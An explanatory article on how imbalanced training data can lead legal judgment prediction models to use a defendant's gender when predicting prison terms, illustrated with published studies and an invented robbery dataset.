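# Gender bias from data imbalance in legal judgment prediction

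## What does a legal judgment prediction model learn from?

Legal judgment prediction is the natural language processing task of predicting a court's decision from a written account of the case. Researchers train models for this task on large collections of past judgments. If men and women appear in those judgments in different numbers, for different conduct or with different outcomes, a model can learn to use the defendant's gender to predict the sentence, even though nobody designed it to do so and the law may forbid it.

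The word "prediction" is a little misleading, because models in this field typically predict the final outcome of a case that is already over (*From Arraignment to Resolution*, 2026). The court's judgment contains both the facts and the decision, so researchers split the document, give the model the facts and compare its answer with the decision.

### From a fact description to a number of months

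In criminal cases, a legal judgment prediction model usually takes as input the fact description, the part of the judgment that recounts what happened. It predicts the applicable law articles (provisions of the criminal code), the charge (the offence of which the court convicted the defendant) and the prison term (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *The Cases LJP Never Sees*). The rules of a 2018 Chinese competition (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018, *Overview of CAIL2018*) set the output format that most later work follows: a list of articles, a list of charges and the prison term as a whole number of months.

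*LJPCHECK* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a defendant named Liu who deliberately strikes a victim named Wang with a glass bottle and badly cuts Wang's face. The applicable provision is Article 234 of China's Criminal Law, the charge is intentional injury, and the term is 36 months.

According to *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025), a Chinese judge sets a prison term by choosing a legal starting point, then setting a baseline sentence that reflects the facts of the crime, and then adjusting it. Article 234 provides for up to three years in the basic case, three to ten years for severe injury, and ten years or more if the victim dies or the attacker uses especially cruel means. Surrendering to the police or obtaining the victim's forgiveness shortens the term, and reoffending lengthens it.

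A typical neural model does not have to follow these stages. It breaks the text into words or characters, converts each into a list of numbers, and combines these into a single list that represents the whole document. In *LEVEN* (2022), three small output layers then use this list to predict the articles, the charge and the term. For Liu, the last layer might output 30, meaning 30 months. The calculation does not guarantee that the 30 came from the bottle and the wounds rather than from some other part of the text.

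Predicting the prison term is much harder than predicting the law article or the charge. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LegalEvolver*, trained a language model to search statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines before answering. On a test of 1,000 cases spread evenly across charges, it predicted the right article in 82.1% of cases and the right charge in 79.4%, but the right prison term in only 22.1%. Part of the reason is that the input omits relevant facts. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, examined 100 examples to see where their model went wrong, and found that some lacked information needed for an accurate prediction, such as whether the defendant had offended before. The prison term is also the natural place to look for unequal treatment. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Equality before the Law*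 that courts seldom convict a thief of fraud by mistake, whereas they often give different prison terms for similar thefts.

### The judgments in the data

Most of this work uses CAIL2018, a dataset named after the Chinese AI and Law challenge. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, where the Supreme People's Court publishes decisions. They removed documents that were not judgments, such as notices and conciliation statements, and cases with more than one defendant, which are much harder to predict. They also removed charges and articles that occurred fewer than 30 times, along with the general provisions at the start of the criminal code. This left 2,676,075 cases covering 183 law articles and 202 charges, each labelled with its articles, charges and prison term.

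The ten most common charges account for 79.0% of these cases, and the ten rarest for 0.12%. A convolutional neural network, one of the simple models that Xiao and colleagues tried, predicted charges with 97.6% accuracy. But when they calculated the share of cases it recognised for each charge and averaged those shares, the result was 21.4%. Its overall accuracy was high because it did well on common charges. Overall accuracy can hide poor results for any small group of defendants in the same way.

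Prison terms are also unevenly distributed, and the distribution varies by crime. In Wang and colleagues' figures for nine crimes, 95% of theft sentences are below three years and almost none reach ten. For fraud, 55% are below three years and 11% are ten years or more. For disrupting public service, the share below three years rounds to 100%.

The other dataset that recurs in this literature comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. It contains about 11,000 cases, and the task is to predict which articles of the Convention, if any, the state violated. The gender of interest is that of the applicant who brought the complaint. No one is sentenced in these cases, so results from this dataset are not direct evidence about prison terms.

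### Training and testing

A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns words into a prediction. During training, a computer runs the model on a batch of past cases, measures how far each prediction is from the real outcome, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this process for many batches.

The measure of error is called the loss. For prison terms Wang and colleagues use the squared difference of logarithms:

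loss = (log *y* − log *ŷ*)²

Here *y* is the term the court imposed and *ŷ* is the model's prediction. If the court gave Liu 36 months and the model predicts 30, the loss is about 0.033. The logarithms make the error relative to the length of the sentence, so a prediction that is six months too long gives a loss of about 0.16 when the court gave 12 months, but only about 0.002 when it gave 120. Chen and colleagues also wanted this property for their own, slightly different loss.

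Two features of this procedure matter for gender. First, it averages error over all cases, and most of the defendants are men. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) used a subset of the Chinese data in which the defendant's gender is known, and 73,952 of its 80,000 training cases (92%) had male defendants. When every case counts equally, errors on women's cases make up only a small part of the average that training reduces. Second, the formula does not account for the reasons behind a prediction. If giving weight to a word lowers the average error, training will tend to give it weight, whether the word describes the injury or the person who caused it.

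Researchers then test the trained model on held-out cases, which were not used in training. Xiao and colleagues randomly split one pool of cases into 1,710,856 for training and 965,219 for testing. Such a test shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases. It cannot show whether the model relies on lawful considerations, because any pattern that runs through the training cases, lawful or not, also runs through the test cases. If courts gave women shorter terms for the same conduct, a model that reproduced the difference would score better than one that ignored it. The 2018 competition also ranked entrants on 35,922 newer judgments, collected after the models were final, but these came from the same website and court system.

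The scoring can also be too coarse to reflect a difference between predictions for men and women. Zhong and colleagues awarded full marks for any prediction within a fixed logarithmic distance of the true term. If the true term is 36 months, a prediction of 30 earns full marks, 24 earns 0.8 of a mark and 12 earns nothing. So if a court gave a man and a woman 36 months each on identical facts, a model could predict 36 for the man and 30 for the woman and still earn full marks.

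### Where gender enters the text

CAIL2018 has no field for gender. The sample record that Xiao and colleagues print consists of a fact description, Article 234, the charge of intentional injury, a sentence of 12 months and a defendant whose name they translate as "Miss./Mr. Hu". Wang and colleagues had to match the cases with the original records on China Judgments Online to find out which defendants were women. A model trained on such data can still discriminate by gender, because the text often reveals it.

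Pronouns are the most direct way for a model to pick up a person's gender. Written Chinese uses different characters for "he" and "she". In the European data, Chalkidis and colleagues identified the applicant's gender from the facts alone by searching for pronouns, "Mr" and "Mrs", and words such as "husband" and "wife". This classified 5,694 of 9,000 training cases; in the rest, the text gave no clear sign or there were several applicants. A neural network given the full text has at least as much information about gender as this search used.

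Sometimes the text states the defendant's gender. One fatal traffic collision case in Zhang and colleagues' collection opens, in its gendered version, with "Defendant Kou XX, female". First names are another cue in many languages, though a weaker one in the Chinese data, where the courts often replace the given name with a placeholder. Family and romantic roles can also suggest gender. In another case, the defendant injured his girlfriend after drinking, and most readers would guess that the defendant was a man even with the pronoun deleted.

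The offence itself is the hardest gender cue to remove. Suppose most women convicted of drug trafficking in some dataset had carried a package for a partner, and few of the men had. The words describing the errand would then be what lawyers call a proxy for gender, even without any gendered terms. But a judge may properly consider the defendant's role, so deleting those words would remove lawful information along with the gender cue.

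### Some statistical terms, and how to read a causal diagram

A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between an input and the outcome that does not reflect a legally relevant effect of that input. Wang and colleagues describe two thefts of phones, each worth 4,000 yuan. The thief who took an iPhone in one region got six months, and the thief who took a Samsung in another got nine. If a dataset contained thousands of such pairs, a model might learn to add three months for the word "Samsung". Its predictions would often be right, even though a phone's brand is not a legal reason for a longer sentence.

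Such links can arise from *confounding*, where a third variable influences both of the linked variables. Serious crimes tend to have long fact descriptions and long prison terms, so the two lengths rise together, even though a longer description does not itself justify a longer prison term.

*Selection bias* is distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter the dataset. Criminal datasets have an obvious source of it. Lu and colleagues point out that judgment prediction sees only the cases that prosecutors chose to take to court. Prosecutors in China drop cases where the evidence is too weak, where the conduct is not a crime, or where they judge that a guilty person needs no punishment. Of the cases that do go to trial, fewer than 0.1% end in acquittal. Now imagine that prosecutors dropped minor thefts by teenagers but pursued minor thefts by adults. Teenage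 thieves in the data would look like more serious offenders than adult ones, simply because the minor teenage cases were missing. (Publication is a further filter, since not every judgment reaches the website.)

A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Sex, age, disability and ethnic origin are protected attributes under European Union law, but the severity of a victim's injury is not.

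Researchers often draw these relationships as causal diagrams. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first would change the second. Where there is no arrow, there is no direct effect. The example of text length looks like this:

length of description ← seriousness of crime → prison term

No arrow connects the two end variables, so neither affects the other. They are still correlated because both depend on the middle variable, the seriousness of the crime. Comparing only crimes of equal seriousness removes the correlation.

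Arrows can also form a chain:

use of a weapon → injury → prison term

Here the weapon does affect the sentence, through the injury it causes. Comparing only cases with equal injuries would hide that effect, so whether it is right to hold a variable fixed depends on the direction of causation.

When two arrows meet, the result is less intuitive:

age of offender → case reaches court ← seriousness of theft

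Age and seriousness might be unrelated across all thefts, but they become related among the thefts that reach court because, as explained above, a teenager's theft had to be serious to get there. A dataset of court judgments contains only cases that reached court, so the correlation is present before any training begins.

For a prediction model the diagram has one more part:

gender → wording of the fact description → predicted prison term

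A case description can reveal the defendant's gender through pronouns, roles or typical details. These words affect the model's prediction only if training has given them some weight, which is likely when gender and sentence are correlated in past cases, whatever the reason. In the well-known robbery example, the supposed reason is that men and women differ in the harm they cause.

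## Why would a model link gender to the penalty for robbery?

*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses robbery to illustrate the general worry that a legal judgment prediction model can reach correct answers for reasons the law does not recognise. (This is Haotian Chen's group, not the one that built the 2019 prison-term network.) A revised version of the argument, *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), drops the robbery example and mentions gender only in passing.

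### The causal model

Chen and colleagues divide a case into four variables. *C* stands for the legally relevant facts, which they call causal information. *N* stands for everything else that finds its way into the text, such as grammar, the writer's habits and the defendant's gender. *T* is the fact description and *Y* is the judgment. The arrows run like this:

Y ← C → T ← N

The facts (*C*) determine the judgment (*Y*), and the facts and the irrelevant information (*N*) together determine the text. There is no arrow from *N* to *Y* because the law does not let grammar or gender affect the outcome. In the paper's example, a 47-year-old white European man named Bob robs Alice of her car. The court will convict Bob of robbery whatever his gender, race, region or age, so those details belong to *N*, and only the robbery belongs to *C*.

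Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what the model is predicting. Bob's age is irrelevant to whether he committed robbery, but age can greatly affect a prison term. China's 2014 sentencing guidelines, which Roberts and Pei (2016) translate in *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China*, cut the sentence by 30% to 60% for offenders aged 14 or 15 and by 10% to 50% for those aged 16 or 17. The guidelines make no such adjustment for gender, so gender stays in *N* for both predictions.

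The model rests on the premise that the same facts lead to the same judgment whoever the judge is, which is at best roughly true. Wu (吴, 2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The limits of sentencing discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The identity of the judge explained between 5% and 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, but a few departed from it markedly, some across several offences. So *C* does not fully determine *Y*, even leaving gender aside.

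There is also a slip in how Chen and colleagues state the independence of gender and judgment. They write that the rule of law makes *N* independent of *Y*, and also that *N* and *C* can be correlated. Taken literally, these statements conflict. If men's robberies do more harm, and harm lengthens sentences, then gender and sentence are correlated even where every judge is impartial. What impartiality requires is weaker:

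P(Y | C, N) = P(Y | C)

The vertical bar means "given". The robber's gender may help a lot in predicting the sentence across all robberies, but it doesn't help among robberies with the same legally relevant facts.

### Many rules, one test score

Ideally, a model would learn P(Y | C), the probability of a judgment given the legally relevant facts. But nobody can list every such fact in every case, so researchers train models on P(Y | T), the probability of a judgment given the whole text. The text contains other information, *N*, as well as *C*, and doesn't label which words belong to each.

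A simplified rule for prison terms shows what this allows:

predicted term = *a* + *b* × harm + *c* × male

Here "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and training sets *a*, *b* and *c*. A lawful rule has *c* = 0. Chen and colleagues point out that the coefficients of irrelevant variables in a linear model like this one could be set to zero if those variables were identified. Ordinary training does not identify them, so *c* takes whatever value lowers the average error.

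Several different rules may then fit the same cases. Chen and colleagues count 25 possible results of training, one for each way to draw arrows among *C*, *N* and *Y* without forming a loop. Each of the three pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 27 combinations, and two of those form loops. By their account, 11 of the 25 are optimal, meaning they can reduce the training loss to zero. Only one of the 11 is the lawful rule, in which the judgment depends on *C* alone. Training involves random steps, so the rule a model learns depends partly on chance.

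The claim that 11 rules tie for first place seems too strong for gender. A rule that used gender alone could reach zero loss only if every man got one term and every woman got another. A rule that used *C* alone could not fit every sentence exactly either if, as Wu found, the outcome also varies with the judge. A model that does reach zero loss on such data must use something besides the legal facts, even if it only memorises individual cases. The more realistic worry is a rule that relies mainly on harm but has *c* somewhat above zero.

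An ordinary test will not expose that rule, because the test cases contain the same correlation between gender and sentence as the training cases. Researchers call a feature that a model can exploit this way a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reviews several definitions. Under the causal definition, a shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer without causing it, so the correlation becomes unreliable when the process that generates the data changes. For instance, if women's robberies became as violent as men's, a rule that gave women shorter terms would start to fail, while a rule based on harm would still work.

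### What should decide the term for robbery

Article 263 of China's Criminal Law sets two ranges. In the English text that appears in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), taking property by violence, coercion or any other method carries three to ten years and a fine. The range rises to ten years or more, life imprisonment or death, with a fine or confiscation of property, in any of eight circumstances:

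- entering someone's home to rob;
- robbing on public transport;
- robbing a bank or other financial institution;
- robbing several times, or taking a large amount;
- causing serious injury or death;
- impersonating a soldier or police officer;
- using a gun;
- taking military supplies, or supplies for emergency or disaster relief.

Within these ranges, the 2014 guidelines set a starting point, which according to Roberts and Pei is three to six years for an ordinary robbery by someone with no earlier robbery conviction, six to ten years for someone who has one, and ten to thirteen years for an aggravated robbery. The judge then raises the figure for matters such as the amount taken, the number of counts and the consequences. Next, the judge considers 14 adjusting factors. For example, being an accessory reduces the sentence by 20% to 50%, voluntary surrender reduces it by up to 40%, and a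 repeat offence adds 10% to 40%. Finally, the judge may adjust the result by up to 20% in view of the whole case.

The defendant's gender appears neither in Article 263 nor among the 14 factors. The victim's sex can matter indirectly, since the guidelines allow an increase of up to 20% when the victim is pregnant. A word that reveals someone's sex can therefore be relevant, and a model has to work out whom it describes.

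These figures come from the 2014 guidelines. Luo (罗, 2021) reported for the Xinhua news agency that newer guidelines took effect on 1 July 2021 and cover 23 common crimes, including robbery. The 2014 version is still a better guide to CAIL2018, whose judgments predate the change.

Under this scheme, the penalty for robbery jumps when the victim is seriously injured. The starting sentence for a first-time robber may be three years if the victim is unhurt, but it is ten or more if the victim is seriously injured. A model that misses the injury will be wrong by years, so any other word that hints at the injury helps its predictions a lot.

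### The robbery example as published

Chen and colleagues give the example in three sentences. Set out as steps, it runs as follows:

1. Men are stronger than women and can therefore cause more serious damage in a robbery.
2. Courts can therefore punish male robbers more harshly than female ones.
3. Random sampling picks up more cases in which men cause serious damage.
4. A model trained on the sample misunderstands the relationship between gender and penalty, and relies on the correlation to improve its score on the test set.

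They offer this as an illustration and give no sentencing statistics or source for the claim about damage. Even if that claim is true, strength bears directly on only one of the eight aggravating circumstances, serious injury or death. It has no obvious connection with robbing a bank, posing as a police officer or carrying a gun, and a gun puts a robbery in the higher range even if nobody gets hurt. Male and female robbers might well differ in these other respects too, but for reasons other than strength.

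Suppose the first step is true all the same. The causal chain is then:

gender → strength → harm → prison term

Every arrow describes something that happens in the world before anyone collects a dataset. Even in a dataset of every robbery judgment ever made, men would still have longer average terms. Random sampling cannot create the link, because a random sample has the same proportions as its population, apart from chance variation, so the third step of the example does not help explain the link.

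### Is this selection bias?

Chen and colleagues treat "data imbalance" and "selection bias" as two names for one problem, but the robbery example is mainly one of data imbalance. Men and serious harm occur together in the data more often than women and serious harm. Selection bias would require a process that makes some cases more likely than others to enter the dataset, and the example describes none.

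Such a process could exist. For example, Xiao and colleagues removed every case with more than one defendant from CAIL2018. If women who rob usually do so as minor members of a group, that step would have discarded most of their robberies and left an unrepresentative remainder. Prosecutors might also drop women's less serious cases more often than men's. The women left in the data would then look more dangerous than women who rob in general, which would work against the pattern in the example. Chance is another possibility, since a few unusual cases can shift the average for women in a small dataset. These explanations differ from the one about strength, and each requires different evidence.

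Chen and colleagues say that correlations arise from causation, confounding or selection, and that a model should learn only those that arise from causation. But their own example assumes that gender affects the harm caused and that harm affects the penalty, so the correlation between gender and penalty does arise from causation. Gender is still an improper basis for a prediction, because the law attaches the penalty to the harm and not to the gender of the person who caused it. A purely statistical definition of a spurious correlation leaves that out, so the definition has to refer to legally relevant effects.

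In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues add "social unfairness" to the sampling process and the rules of language as sources of imbalance, but they don't explain what it includes. If it includes judges punishing men more harshly than women for the same harm, differences in harm would no longer fully explain the link between gender and sentence. This would be label bias, and a model could reproduce it even with perfect information about every injury.

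### Why would gender help a model that can see the harm?

If judges are impartial, so that the term depends only on the legally relevant facts, the robbery example also requires that the description omit some of those facts or that the model extract them imperfectly. Chen and colleagues do not spell out this condition. When the description is complete and the model extracts the facts without error, gender adds no information, and the best value of *c* in the rule above is zero. Men would still receive longer predicted terms on average, but only because they did more harm. A man and a woman who caused the same harm would receive the same prediction.

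Gender can help a model predict the penalty when the fact description leaves out details about the harm. For example, the description might mention that the robber pushed the victim to the ground and injured her, but omit the severity of the injury, which the court knew from a medical report. If men's robberies more often involve severe injuries, the model can lower its average error by using gender as a proxy for severity and predicting a longer sentence for a man than for a woman. The prediction is then too long for a man who caused a slight injury and too short for a woman who caused a severe one, even though both kinds of error may be small on average across the dataset.

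The same can happen when the description contains the facts but the model extracts them poorly. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023) built artificial datasets in which they could separately vary how reliably each of two features indicated the answer and how easily a model could extract it. They found that models could rely too heavily on an easy feature instead of a more reliable one. In a robbery case, the defendant's gender may take a single word, while the severity of an injury may be spread over several sentences of medical detail. Gender is therefore plausibly the easier feature, although Hermann and colleagues did not study legal texts.

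Even perfect information about harm may not stop a model from relying on gender. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a task with two possible answers and one feature that always indicated the right one. A second feature, the shortcut, agreed with the right answer in 90% of training examples, and its numerical values were ten times as large. The other 298 features were random noise. A simple linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. But it had relied on the shortcut, so its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, on new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the answer only 10% of the time.

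The model relied on the shortcut because of how it was trained. Puli and colleagues used log-loss, a common measure of error in classification, which pushes a linear model towards the smallest weights that separate the categories by a given margin. Because the shortcut's values were large, a small weight on it was enough to classify most examples. The model classified the exceptions by memorising their random noise. The weights on the shortcut and the noise were together smaller than those needed to rely on the perfect feature.

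How far this carries over to robbery is uncertain. Gender surely predicts a sentence much less well than a feature that is right 90% of the time. The loss function matters too. The squared loss that Wang and colleagues use for prison terms reaches zero only when every prediction equals its target. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, with more examples than features, the only rule that achieves this uses the perfect feature alone. Their result therefore applies more clearly to models that predict charges or law articles, or that sort prison terms into bands and train with log-loss, than to models that predict a number of months. Still, it shows that a model won't necessarily use the facts just because they are all in the text.

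### What Chen and colleagues tested

None of the experiments involved robbery or prison sentences. Chen and colleagues used the European Court of Human Rights cases to predict which articles the court found the state had violated (Task A) and which articles the applicant alleged it had violated (Task B). Only Task A concerns a court's decision. Their other dataset, LEDGAR, consists of clauses from American company contracts, and the task is to sort 80,000 of them into 100 categories. No dataset had a variable for gender.

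On the advice of legal experts, Chen and colleagues made eight kinds of small edit to the texts and checked whether the predictions changed. Six kinds masked a function word (a grammatical word such as "the" or "of"), any single word, a punctuation mark, an auxiliary verb, an article or a preposition. The other two removed a paragraph number or the dot after it. The experts judged that such edits would always or usually leave the correct answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues also proposed two methods, CIESAM and CASAM, for making models less sensitive to irrelevant text.

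Small changes to the text altered the predictions of Legal-BERT, a language model with extra training on legal documents. One description contained "the first applicant" in square brackets, and Legal-BERT predicted that the state had violated no article. When the researchers masked the opening bracket, the model predicted violations of six articles, including those on liberty, religion and expression. (The 2022 text lists five.) In another case, masking the word "the" changed the prediction from a violation of Article 3 to violations of Articles 3 and 5.

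Reversals like these were rare. Masking a punctuation mark changed 0.18% of Legal-BERT's Task A predictions, and masking any single word changed 0.34%. The 2022 version nevertheless states that irrelevant edits altered at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, which its results table does not support. The 2024 version replaces this with "at most 11.27%", a figure from the contract clauses, where a single word such as "vegetables" may properly decide the category. Results also varied a lot between models. Masking a single word changed 18.11% of Task A predictions for Longformer, which is designed for long documents.

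Chen and colleagues also asked which words mattered most. They masked each word in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct answer fell:

importance of a word = score with the word − score without it

They then kept only the top 5% of words in each document. Legal-BERT still had an F1 score of 66.7%, or 92.13% of the 72.4% it scored with the full text. (F1 combines the share of predicted violations that were correct with the share of real violations that the model found.) The most common items kept were "the", the full stop, "of", the comma, "to" and "and".

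There are two reasons to be cautious about taking this as evidence that the model ignores the facts. First, the researchers chose which words to keep by ranking them by their effect on the score for the *correct* answer. That selection probably helps the model get the answer right again, and words chosen without knowing the answer might have done much worse. Second, common words such as "the" would top the list even if the researchers had picked words at random. Chen and colleagues found that the frequencies of the important words resembled those in the training text, and took this as a sign that the model had absorbed the imbalance of the data. But the frequencies would also match if "the" were no more likely to be important, per occurrence, than any other word. To show that the model relies disproportionately on function words, one would have to compare how often each word made the top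 5% with how often it occurred.

The bracket is the more persuasive finding because it shows that a legal prediction can depend on a mark with no legal meaning. Training on past judgments therefore does not reliably exclude irrelevant information. Gender is irrelevant information too, so the finding makes the robbery example more credible than pure speculation.

The effect of a bracket is only weak evidence for the effect of a gendered word. The bracket reversal looks like instability, because nobody would expect brackets to correlate with serious violations across thousands of cases. In the robbery example, the word "male" is supposed to have a steady effect in one direction, because it correlates with harm. A model could be sensitive to punctuation and still treat men and women alike, or it could be almost unaffected by punctuation and add several months to every man's sentence. To tell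 these apart, a researcher would have to change only the robber's gender in the description, and none of the eight edits did that.

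## Which kinds of data imbalance create the link?

Men's and women's robbery cases can differ in number, in the harm done, in which cases reach the dataset and in how judges treated the defendants. In real judgments, all four differences can occur at once, so it is hard to tell which one led a model to use gender. Researchers can introduce them one at a time in a synthetic dataset.

### An invented dataset of robberies

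A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 robbery judgments, 900 against men and 100 against women. The men caused serious harm in 60% of their cases and the women in 30%. The judges ignore gender and impose sentences of 60 months for serious harm and 36 months for minor harm.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm (60 months) | 540 | 30 |
| Minor harm (36 months) | 360 | 70 |
| Mean prison term | 50.4 months | 43.2 months |

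Men receive 7.2 months more on average, although no judge treated anyone differently because of gender. If every fact description makes clear whether the harm was serious, a model can predict every term exactly with the rule "36 months, plus 24 if the harm was serious", and gender gets no weight.

Now suppose the descriptions are less clear. For both men and women, one in five serious robberies reads like a minor one, and one in five minor robberies reads like a serious one.

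Take the cases that read as serious. Among the men there are 504 of them, made up of 432 robberies that really were serious and 72 that were not. A man whose case reads as serious therefore caused serious harm with a probability of 432/504, or 85.7%. Among the women there are only 38 such cases, 24 of them really serious, which gives 63.2%. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean term in each group of cases:

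man: 0.857 × 60 + 0.143 × 36 = 56.6 months

woman: 0.632 × 60 + 0.368 × 36 = 51.2 months

For cases that read as minor, the same calculation gives 42.5 months for a man and 38.3 for a woman. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate combines what the text indicates with how common serious harm was among robbers of that gender. So two descriptions that differ only in the robber's gender get predictions about four or five months apart.

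Predictions are less accurate for people who do not fit their group's pattern. Averaged over clear and misleading descriptions, the prediction for a woman who caused serious harm is 48.6 months, which is 11.4 months too short. For a man who caused minor harm, it is 45.4 months, which is 9.4 months too long. The corresponding errors are 6.2 months for men who caused serious harm and 4.9 months for women who caused minor harm.

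This would barely show up in a benchmark. The best model that ignores gender predicts 56.2 months for every case that reads as serious and 42.0 for every case that reads as minor, with a mean squared error of 91.0. Using gender lowers the error by about 2%, to 89.0. A developer comparing the two models would choose the one that uses gender and could not tell from the score why it did slightly better.

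Ignoring gender also causes errors. The gender-blind model overestimates the women's sentences, predicting an average of 47.4 months when they received 43.2. The model that uses gender is right on average for both groups, but it predicts different sentences for a man and a woman with the same description.

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved an early general version of this result for linear regression. In their set-up a person's true characteristics determine the outcome, but the model sees them only through random noise. The noise is equally strong for everyone, the outcomes are unbiased and the data are unlimited. With a single characteristic, the weight that the best model puts on group membership is:

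weight = effect × difference in group means × noise / (noise + spread within groups)

"Effect" is how much the characteristic changes the outcome, and noise and spread are both variances. The weight is zero if there is no noise or if the groups have the same mean. Otherwise it grows with the noise. The invented robbery data involve a misread category instead of noise added to a number, but they behave in the same way:

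| How often the text indicates the harm correctly | Extra months for a man, text reads as serious | Extra months for a man, text reads as minor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 70% | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets on crime rates, law students and school pupils. As they added more noise, the weight on group membership rose wherever the group means differed. Among the 20,798 law students, men and women had almost the same average grades, and noise did not make the predictions systematically too high for one sex and too low for the other.

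### Too few women

The 900-to-100 split did not affect the predictions of 56.6 and 51.2 months, because each comes from cases of one gender only. A shortage of women does not by itself create a systematic link between gender and sentence. If both groups caused serious harm in half their cases, both would average 48 months whether the dataset contained 100 women or 100,000.

A shortage of women's cases does create noise. With harm rates of 50%, the mean term in a random sample of 100 women would typically differ from the true mean by about 1.2 months, compared with 0.4 months for 900 men. About one such dataset in 20 would show a gap of more than 2.5 months between men's and women's mean terms by chance, in either direction. A flexible model could learn that gap. Unlike the effects of the other kinds of imbalance, this noise shrinks as researchers collect more cases.

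Having few women's cases can cause another problem if the model needs to learn something specific to them. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the training loss into a majority part and a minority part. When the minority is small, training first produces what they call a stereotypical predictor, which fits the majority and neglects whatever is particular to the minority. They proved that training past this stage can take a long time.

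In an image-sorting experiment where the minority made up about 3% of the data, a network first trained on the majority alone needed an average of 469 passes through the full data to approach the network that fits both groups. The parameters of the two networks differed by only about 0.6%.

In the invented robbery data, a model that stopped at the stereotypical stage would treat everyone as a man. It would predict 56.6 or 42.5 months for women too, which would be 4.7 months too long on average. This error disadvantages women, but it arises because the model has not learned to use gender. Women are also underrepresented in Chalkidis and colleagues' Chinese data, though the imbalance is less extreme than in the image experiment.

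### Harm that is uneven between men and women

The invented dataset creates the link because serious harm occurs more often with male defendants than with female defendants. Copying each woman's case nine times would give the dataset 900 cases of each gender, but the proportion of women's cases that involve serious harm would stay the same.

Copying the women's cases does not change the prediction for women. The number that read as serious rises from 38 to 342, and the number of those that are really serious rises from 24 to 216, so the proportion is still 63.2% and the best prediction is still 51.2 months. Predictions for men do not change either.

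Copying women's cases makes gender more useful to the model. When women were a tenth of the cases, using gender lowered the mean squared error by 2.0. In the enlarged dataset, it lowers the error by 5.6, from 91.6 to 86.0, because women's cases now count for half of the average. A model that might not have learned to use gender from the original data is therefore more likely to do so after copying.

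Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that equalising group sizes or the numbers of each outcome does not make group and outcome independent. One of their experiments resembles the legal case because the group appeared only in the wording. They took Amazon reviews that readers had marked as helpful or unhelpful and altered common words such as "the" and "my" in one of two ways, so that the type of alteration correlated with helpfulness. They then balanced the numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews and trained a language model to tell them apart.

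On new reviews in which the alteration no longer correlated with helpfulness, the model was right 55.8% of the time overall. In the worst combination of alteration and outcome it was right only 9.2% of the time. Balancing the outcomes had left the model free to rely on the altered words. (Balancing group and outcome jointly is a different operation, with costs of its own, and belongs with the remedies.)

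### Cases that are missing from the data

A gap can also appear in the data when none exists among offenders. Suppose 50% of robberies cause serious harm, whether men or women commit them, but half of the men's minor cases never enter the dataset, perhaps because prosecutors drop them. Serious cases then make up two thirds of the men's remaining judgments. Men's sentences average 52 months and women's 48, even though the judges are impartial and there is no real difference in behaviour.

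If the descriptions are right 80% of the time, the best predictions on this dataset are 57.3 months for a man and 55.2 for a woman when the text reads as serious, and 44.0 and 40.8 when it reads as minor. If the dataset included every robbery, the women's figures would be correct for both genders. A lawyer using the model to advise a man whose minor case would normally be missing from the dataset would get an estimate that is too long, by about three months if the text reads as minor. Testing the model on held-out judgments would not reveal the error, because the same kinds of cases are missing from them.

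The filter here removed cases according to harm, so a model with perfect information about harm would still predict 60 and 36 months for men and women alike. A filter that removes cases according to sentence length is worse, because it can bias even that model. Suppose judges impose 30 or 42 months for minor harm, equally often and regardless of gender, for reasons the text leaves out. If half of the men's 30-month judgments go unpublished, minor cases in the data average 38 months for men and 36 for women. The model would then predict two more months for men in these cases.

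### Unequal treatment by the judges

To add label bias to the example, suppose judges take six months off every woman's sentence, imposing 54 months for serious harm and 30 for minor harm. Even with the harm fully visible, the rule that fits every judgment exactly now includes gender:

predicted term = 30 + 24 × serious harm + 6 × male

If the descriptions are also only 80% reliable and harm is uneven as before, the two effects add together. The prediction for a man is then 11.4 months higher than for a woman when the text reads as serious, and 10.2 months higher when it reads as minor.

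Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, produced this effect deliberately in real documents. They had 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20. They raised men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowered women's by the same amount, then trained models to predict the altered scores from a numerical representation of the application. To measure the models' bias, they rewrote names, pronouns, titles and other cues to make the same application look male or female, and compared the predictions. They proved that, with label bias of this form:

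bias = bias without the alteration + 2*b* × how far the text reveals gender

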